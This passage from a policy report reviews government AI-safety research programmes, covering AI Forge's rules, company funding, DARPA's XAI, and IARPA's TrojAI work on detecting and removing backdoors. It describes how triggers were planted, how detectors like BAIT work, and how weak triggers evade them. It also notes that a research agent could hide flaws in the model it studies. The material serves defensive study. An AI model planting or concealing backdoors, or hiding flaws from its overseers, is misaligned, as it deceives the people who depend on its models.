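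Users have to upload the model, which is easy if it is open-weight or they built it themselves. Customers who only rent access to a commercial model do not have the file, so Mjölnir depends on the developer being willing to provide a copy.

### Who may take part

Only American universities and military academies may lead an AI Forge project. They may hire consultants or bring in industry partners if Riverside approves, but they may not include staff from national laboratories, other federally funded research centres or non-academic federal agencies. So Lawrence Livermore's researchers could not join a team, although they helped to build Mjölnir.

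A project's leader and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. In June DARPA expected to apply the same rule to all key researchers, but the first round was slightly more open. A foreign researcher working in the United States on an H-1B visa, for example, could be a project's technical lead. Foreign participants, including permanent residents, need a separate written justification and an identity check, and AI Forge must approve them before they join the pitch phase.

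These rules fit a wider effort to protect military research. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new measures against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. AI Forge calls its projects fundamental research and wants them to publish their software for anyone to download. The checks therefore do less for its results, which a foreign government could read a year later, than they would for classified work or unreleased code. They might still protect the computers, model access and details of unpublished weaknesses that researchers handle during a project.

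The limit of one abstract per university gives the University of Central Arkansas as many chances as MIT and stops a few large universities from overwhelming the reviewers. But a university with good ideas on both interpretability and adversarial robustness can submit only one of them. The team behind the other could join another university's abstract as a partner, since that doesn't count towards its own university's limit, but it would have to let someone else lead.

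The Alignment Project supports research in eight countries, which makes it more useful to a field whose experts are spread around the world. Neither programme can yet show whether its rules produced better research. A fair test would compare what eligible and ineligible teams achieved with similar funding.

### Access to models and their internals

Computing credits help because many university teams could not otherwise afford to run the largest models for long. In September 2026 the NSF also launched a centre to widen access to computing power and other resources for AI research, as Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

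Credits for a commercial model usually let a team send it text and read the replies, but not see the numbers it computes. Text access is enough to test an agent or restart it from an earlier step, but training a probe or patching a component's output requires those numbers. NSF says the AI Forge forum will combine academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise", but in its first-round guidance AI Forge only asks teams to estimate the computing or model credits they need and does not promise access to a model's weights.

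Outside researchers do much of their interpretability work on open-weight models such as Qwen, and their findings may not hold for models whose weights they cannot access. When Neel Nanda's team tried Anthropic's Jacobian lens on Qwen, they reproduced the main results from Claude, but not every detail.

Access to data matters too. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were less accurate when its researchers used public conversations instead of private ones, and an outside team would have had only the public ones, however much computing power it had.

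A company could solve this by letting outsiders work inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors are the clearest follow-through so far. Apollo Research's four-month stay amounts to 24 person-months of work, while the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days. The longer stay should give Apollo time to run an experiment, find a problem with it and run it again.

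Four months is still a short time to follow a model from training through use to its successor. OpenAI also controls the records, accounts and models that Apollo needs, so Apollo's independence depends on whether it can say publicly when OpenAI has not provided something it asked for.

Embedded evaluation also fits poorly with AI Forge's preference for open results. A university team working on a company's unreleased model could probably publish its software, but perhaps not the weights, training records or conversations that another team would need to repeat the experiment. One solution is to publish the method along with results on an open-weight model, then let a second embedded team check the confidential results. The second team should come from a different organisation, so the two teams are less likely to make the same mistakes.

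### Projects of one year

A year is a long time in AI development. During a project that ran from January 2027 to January 2028, DARPA would revise its challenges about twice, and the models would change as well. A team that had spent its grant building a monitor for GPT-5.5's written reasoning might have little time left to test it on GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at altering its reasoning.

A year is short for some research, though. In its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, because slow paperwork would delay a fast project. A team that takes three months to recruit a researcher loses a quarter of a one-year project, and a doctoral student who joins will probably still be working on the thesis when the funding ends. A team can forecast how a model will behave after release, wait for the results, improve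 its method and try again only if the release dates happen to fit its schedule.

The Department of War funds other university research for much longer. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* describes awards for basic science that last five years if the research makes progress and Congress provides the money. A team funded for five years could test agents from several generations of models and see whether failures between the agents become less common. But it could also spend years on a question that the first new model makes irrelevant.

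Short projects therefore suit tools, such as software for restarting agents, and long ones suit theory and repeated measurement. Canada's option of a second year is a sensible compromise for work that turns out well. AI Forge's six-monthly calls could serve the same purpose if the council accepts follow-up projects, but a team would have to compete again under a new list of challenges.

Teams can also make their tools easy to test on new models. If the failure-tracing team wrote its software so that changing the model took an afternoon, it could repeat its main experiment just before the demonstration on a model released that month. The council would then learn whether the tool still worked after at least one change of model. Permissive licensing lets others run the same test after the grant ends.

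### When the companies help to pay

OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project, and some of the research may be critical of their products.

There is a good argument for taking AI companies' money. They profit from AI and create many of the risks, so it is fair that they pay for some of the research. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that the field needed independent teams to test different approaches. A grant from a fund led by a government institute also gives researchers more distance from a company than a contract with it would.

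Company support may lead researchers to avoid certain questions, which is a bigger worry than a company ordering them to change a result. A professor who hopes for another grant, more credits or early access to a model has a reason to study a general weakness instead of one company's broken promise. This would be hard to detect, since nobody would see the proposals she didn't write.

It also matters whether a backer can choose which projects it funds. The Canadian programme pays for four projects led by researchers in Canada, so money from different backers is not necessarily pooled. If a company could choose in the same way, it might favour research that was unlikely to embarrass it. The UK government's announcement names a board of seven expert advisers, mostly academics, but does not state who made the final decision on each grant or which projects OpenAI's money supports. Publishing both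 details would be an easy way to address concerns about company influence.

The companies influence AI Forge through access and advice. DARPA told universities that company representatives who join the forum may read their responses to the June request. Those responses name leading researchers and describe what each university can do. A company might use them to find partners or to recruit researchers away from a university. DARPA might not mind such recruiting, because it wants talent to move more freely between universities, companies and government.

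Dependence on companies extends well beyond these two programmes. At a White House event in October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that OpenAI promised $200 million and that Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each. None of this was for AI Forge, and a pledge of computing is not comparable to a cash research grant. But a government laboratory that builds its experiments around one company's donated models would find it hard to switch, even after a critical report.

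Public funders have biases too. The Department of War is a customer for the systems that AI Forge's research is meant to improve, so it has more reason to fund a study of how agents fail in a mission than a study of whether the military should use agents at all. Researchers are probably safest if they have several funders with different interests, a written right to publish, and credits that no company can withdraw before the project ends.

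### Could AI systems do some of the research?

More money cannot quickly produce more experienced researchers. AI systems might take over some of the work by proposing explanations, writing experiments and running them overnight. This is part of the AI Security Institute's long-term plan for alignment. AI Forge sees the same possibility partly as a danger, and its second list includes a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research and development.

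The interpretability agent that Haklay and colleagues tested did no better overall than a simpler system. It used Claude Opus 4.1, which is no longer among the strongest models, so newer agents may well do better, though their work would still be hard to grade.

Checking could then become the bottleneck. If agents produced 100 explanations a week and one researcher could check five, a laboratory would need 20 people to keep up. An automatic filter that rejected 90 of the 100 would reduce that to two, but would also reject some correct explanations and pass some that only sounded right. Researchers would have to check a random sample of the rejected explanations to estimate how many were correct.

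If an agent doing safety research is built on the same model it is studying, it could hide that model's flaws, a problem that automated chemistry or mathematics may not have. A laboratory could check the work with another developer's model, but the two models might miss the same flaws, and the laboratory would then depend on two companies for access instead of one.

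## What have earlier government programmes delivered?

AI Forge is too new to judge by its results, but two earlier American programmes with similar aims have finished. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) tried to make AI systems understandable to their users. Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) looked for backdoors that attackers had hidden in models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI. Both programmes began before ChatGPT, when most AI models did one narrow job.

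### Explanations that help people decide

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). An explanation therefore had to help the person who received it, which is harder than just producing one.

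*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) broke this goal into questions a user should be able to answer. Why did the system do that and not something else? When does it succeed, when does it fail, and when can I trust it? How do I correct an error? Testers can check some of the answers directly, for example by showing someone new cases and asking them to predict which ones the system will get wrong.

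In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's three lines of work: models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. They wanted users to trust systems "appropriately", which means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 edits, and a programmer decides whether to accept each verdict.

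| What the programmer sees | Right verdicts she accepts | Wrong verdicts she overrules | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict only | 74 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| The verdict and a helpful explanation | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| The verdict and an explanation that always sounds convincing | 80 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 81 |

The convincing explanation would probably score highest in a survey about trust, since she accepts 99 of the 100 verdicts, but it leads to worse decisions than no explanation. A useful study has to include cases where the AI is wrong and compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the verdict.

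DARPA planned to test the research on two kinds of problem, which Gunning (2016) called data analysis and autonomy in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of briefing slides for bidders. According to DARPA's call, quoted in the forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, some systems would classify events in multimedia data, and others would learn to make decisions for an autonomous system in simulated missions. At the end, DARPA wanted a library of software that other developers could use.

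XAI ended a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Explaining one classification is a much narrower task than explaining why the shop's coder deleted a price check at step 180 of a run. XAI's goal has stayed more relevant than its test problems, since DARPA again calls for explanations that let people predict what a system will do in its current agenda. This suggests that XAI did not solve the problem for today's models, though it doesn't show that XAI failed on the models it studied.

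### How TrojAI set its tests

TrojAI began with the narrower question of whether a given model contained a backdoor, which had a definite answer. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that IARPA wanted software that could scan about 1,000 image classifiers a day without human help. The programme was supposed to take about 24 months.

IARPA's backdoor programme started in 2020 and took much longer. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and to study how to remove backdoors. The last test round was in December 2024. Throughout, the researchers worked as if they were a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect the data or process that produced it.

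Testers from NIST and several laboratories built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For the early image rounds, they pasted a coloured shape, the trigger, onto some training pictures of road signs and gave those pictures the wrong label. Some triggers worked only in a certain colour or position. Others tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. In a later round, a patch could make a model miss one zebra while still detecting the others in the picture.

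The research teams received some of the models to practise on, then submitted detection software that NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might gradually have learned from their scores what the hidden models were like. NIST kept a second hidden set to check for this. In the February 2021 round, the submissions that testers examined often did better on the practice models than on hidden ones, which revealed overfitting to the practice models. They did not do significantly better on the first hidden set than on the second, so there was no clear sign that teams had overfitted to the first hidden set.

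Choosing a score was harder. The programme began with cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how confident it is in a wrong answer. If a detector gives a clean model a probability q of containing a backdoor, its penalty is

−ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.7 when q is 50%, 2.3 when it is 90%, 4.6 when it is 99% and infinite when it is 100%. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the numbers their detectors reported. The programme later made AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its main measure. This shifted the focus back to telling backdoored models from clean ones, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks models. A buyer with a single model also needs to know what score is high enough to reject it, so the work on probabilities was still of some use.

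### How well did the detectors work?

One of the two approaches the teams settled on was weight analysis, in which software looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models to compare them with. It became much less effective as models grew.

In trigger inversion, software tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a road-sign classifier, the software might start with a random patch and repeatedly adjust it to make the model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. If a small patch produces that answer on many pictures, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models. The table gives the best trigger-inversion score in each of six rounds.

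| Task of the models | Date of round | Models in the first hidden set | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Detecting objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting traffic from hijacked computers | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
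| Generating text (language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are good scores on a difficult problem, but a buyer could not expect the detectors to be as useful in practice, because backdoors were far more common in the tests than they probably are in the models people download. A yes-or-no detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an AUROC of 0.90. If one in 1,000 scanned models had a backdoor, that detector would raise about 110 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

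False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Ordinary models also learn mistaken shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" without planting anything. In object detection, patches could fool clean models more than half the time, while the triggers that software reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50–70% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart. Finding natural weaknesses may still be useful to a buyer.

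Scanning became much faster. In one round, software had ten minutes to scan each object-detection model. Existing scanners took about 50 hours, while a new one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds. At five minutes a model, four computers could scan more than 1,000 a day, the rate IARPA originally wanted for image classifiers.

Detectors carried over poorly to other models. Testers ran the software from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, and found that a detector could do well in its own round but badly in the others. One group's software generalised better with each round. Every team had to do substantial extra work to move from images to text, and many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how fast a model had learned in training.

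### A perfect score on language models

In 2021, TrojAI held separate rounds for models that judged sentiment, picked out names and answered questions. Language models could later do all three, which made separate research on each much less useful. Meta released its Llama models in 2023, giving the programme language models that it could alter and share. The programme held its first round on them in April 2024.

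A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts won it with a perfect AUROC. Its method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers, but only 30,000 first tokens of the response. BAIT adds each candidate first token to the end of many unrelated prompts and checks which tokens the model predicts next. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, whereas a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of the attacker's response once given its first token, whatever the prompt.

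The hidden set contained only 12 models. If half had backdoors, a detector that misses nearly 40% of backdoored models could still plausibly have caught all six. The Purdue group also tested BAIT on 125 models, most of which it had prepared itself, and reported an average AUROC of 0.98. This is stronger evidence that the method works on this type of backdoor.

The test also used a type of backdoor that was unusually easy to find. Each trigger and response was a fixed phrase, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge helped the detectors. If the shop's coder instead wrote a different security flaw each time a file mentioned a certain supplier, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to recover.

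Less reliable triggers also caused problems. The official round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later ran the four detectors that had earned perfect scores against 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. An unreliable trigger may still be useful to an attacker, since one that works half the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

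The weakness did not affect all types of detector and model equally. Detectors for an earlier round on question-answering models performed much better on weak triggers, and their AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05.

Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest ones. The claim about detection methods may be too sweeping, since BAIT adapted the older idea of working backwards from a model's behaviour. But the programme tested no models with more than nine billion parameters, and no advanced reasoning models or agents. The results support scanning a small language model for a fixed malicious phrase, though they provide little evidence about whether anyone could find a subtle backdoor in a coding agent.

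### Can researchers remove a backdoor?

A company that has spent millions on a model would rather repair it than throw it away. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity, which combines how much an attack has weakened with how much of the model's ability remains:

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × U′/U

A and A′ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and U and U′ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after it. If a repair cuts an attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

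In the image round, a method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. The method corrects a model's internal activity while the model runs, and its developers had 288 practice models to learn from.

Repairing language models was much harder. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best method scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The score overstates the method's success because the programme also tested repairs on clean models, which were scored only on how much ability they kept. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean. A method that changed nothing would get full marks on those nine and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.43.

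Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, and that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. The shop's owner would be safer replacing a suspicious model than trusting a repair.

### Could people understand what the detectors found?

A reconstructed trigger helps explain bad behaviour by showing what sets it off, but it often looks like a coloured smudge. TrojAI researchers built FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, uses one model to describe it in words, and uses another to redraw it as a clearer picture.

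A 2024 competition tested FEUD and other methods by showing 100 people the reconstructed triggers and asking them to pick the right answer from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. People identified its clownfish 92% of the time but its elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, and averaged about 45% across the 12 triggers that competitors knew in advance. FEUD described the elephant skin as a plate of food with a banana. People did worse on that trigger than they would have by guessing, which fits DARPA's recent warning about fluent but unfaithful explanations.

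The competition tested whether people understood an explanation. To meet XAI's goal, researchers would also have to show that people made better decisions with it, for example by rejecting more backdoored models without rejecting more clean ones.

TrojAI's researchers also trained probes on the internals of 40 language models with known backdoors. The probes achieved an average AUROC of about 0.94, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth layer. But each probe needed labelled examples of the trigger, so it could detect only a backdoor that someone had already found.

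### What remained in use

TrojAI's most lasting product may be its tests. IARPA's programme page links to the datasets, their documentation and the leaderboard, so a researcher with a new detector can compare it with older ones on models already known to contain or lack a trojan, even if nobody would now choose those models for a product. NIST also still tests models on hidden data.

Reese and colleagues write that the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that the programme engaged fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. Their chapter on commercial and governmental impact mainly covers risks and precautions, and names no agency or company that screens its models with a TrojAI detector. Some, particularly intelligence agencies, may do so privately, but the public record shows much more influence on research than on purchasing.

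TrojAI advises organisations to combine several protections, including careful data sourcing, records of where models came from, filters and monitoring. DARPA's AI Forge list includes research on most of these. That research is worth doing because TrojAI's years of work on inspecting finished models did not make it safe to rely on inspection alone.

TrojAI also adapted to new models better than a single fixed test would have. Its first image detectors were of little use on language models, but the testers could build a new round with the same rules. AI Forge's six-monthly lists of challenges give it similar flexibility, but a list does not by itself provide a test. To compare successive projects, AI Forge would also need to keep the old tests running, as TrojAI did.

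### Should anyone judge basic research so soon?

This kind of assessment may undervalue basic research, which often takes many years to prove useful. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Judging the transformer by its number of users in 2019 would have badly underestimated it. The Army Research Office (2019), which issued the call for TrojAI proposals with IARPA, listed the funding as basic scientific research.

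Having few users after five years does not show that research has failed, especially if it has ruled out an approach. For example, TrojAI's finding that weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow could save other researchers years of work, even though it is not a tool that companies can install.

But people remember the transformer because it succeeded, and its success doesn't show how many other projects from 2017 failed. Counting activity doesn't help funders much in deciding what to support next. In a summary table, the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) marks which of 21 federal bodies made some level of effort on each of nine AI research priorities, but the marks don't show what those efforts achieved.

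It is fairer to judge a programme by what it promised and by whether its findings hold up when others test them. TrojAI promised detectors that would work quickly on models the detectors' developers had never seen, and NIST could test that within months. XAI promised better understanding and appropriate trust, which researchers could test with users long before any company adopted the software. AI Forge's teams will have only a year, so adoption would be an unreasonable test for most of them, but each team could reasonably be expected to state in advance what result would count as failure and to let an outside group run the test.
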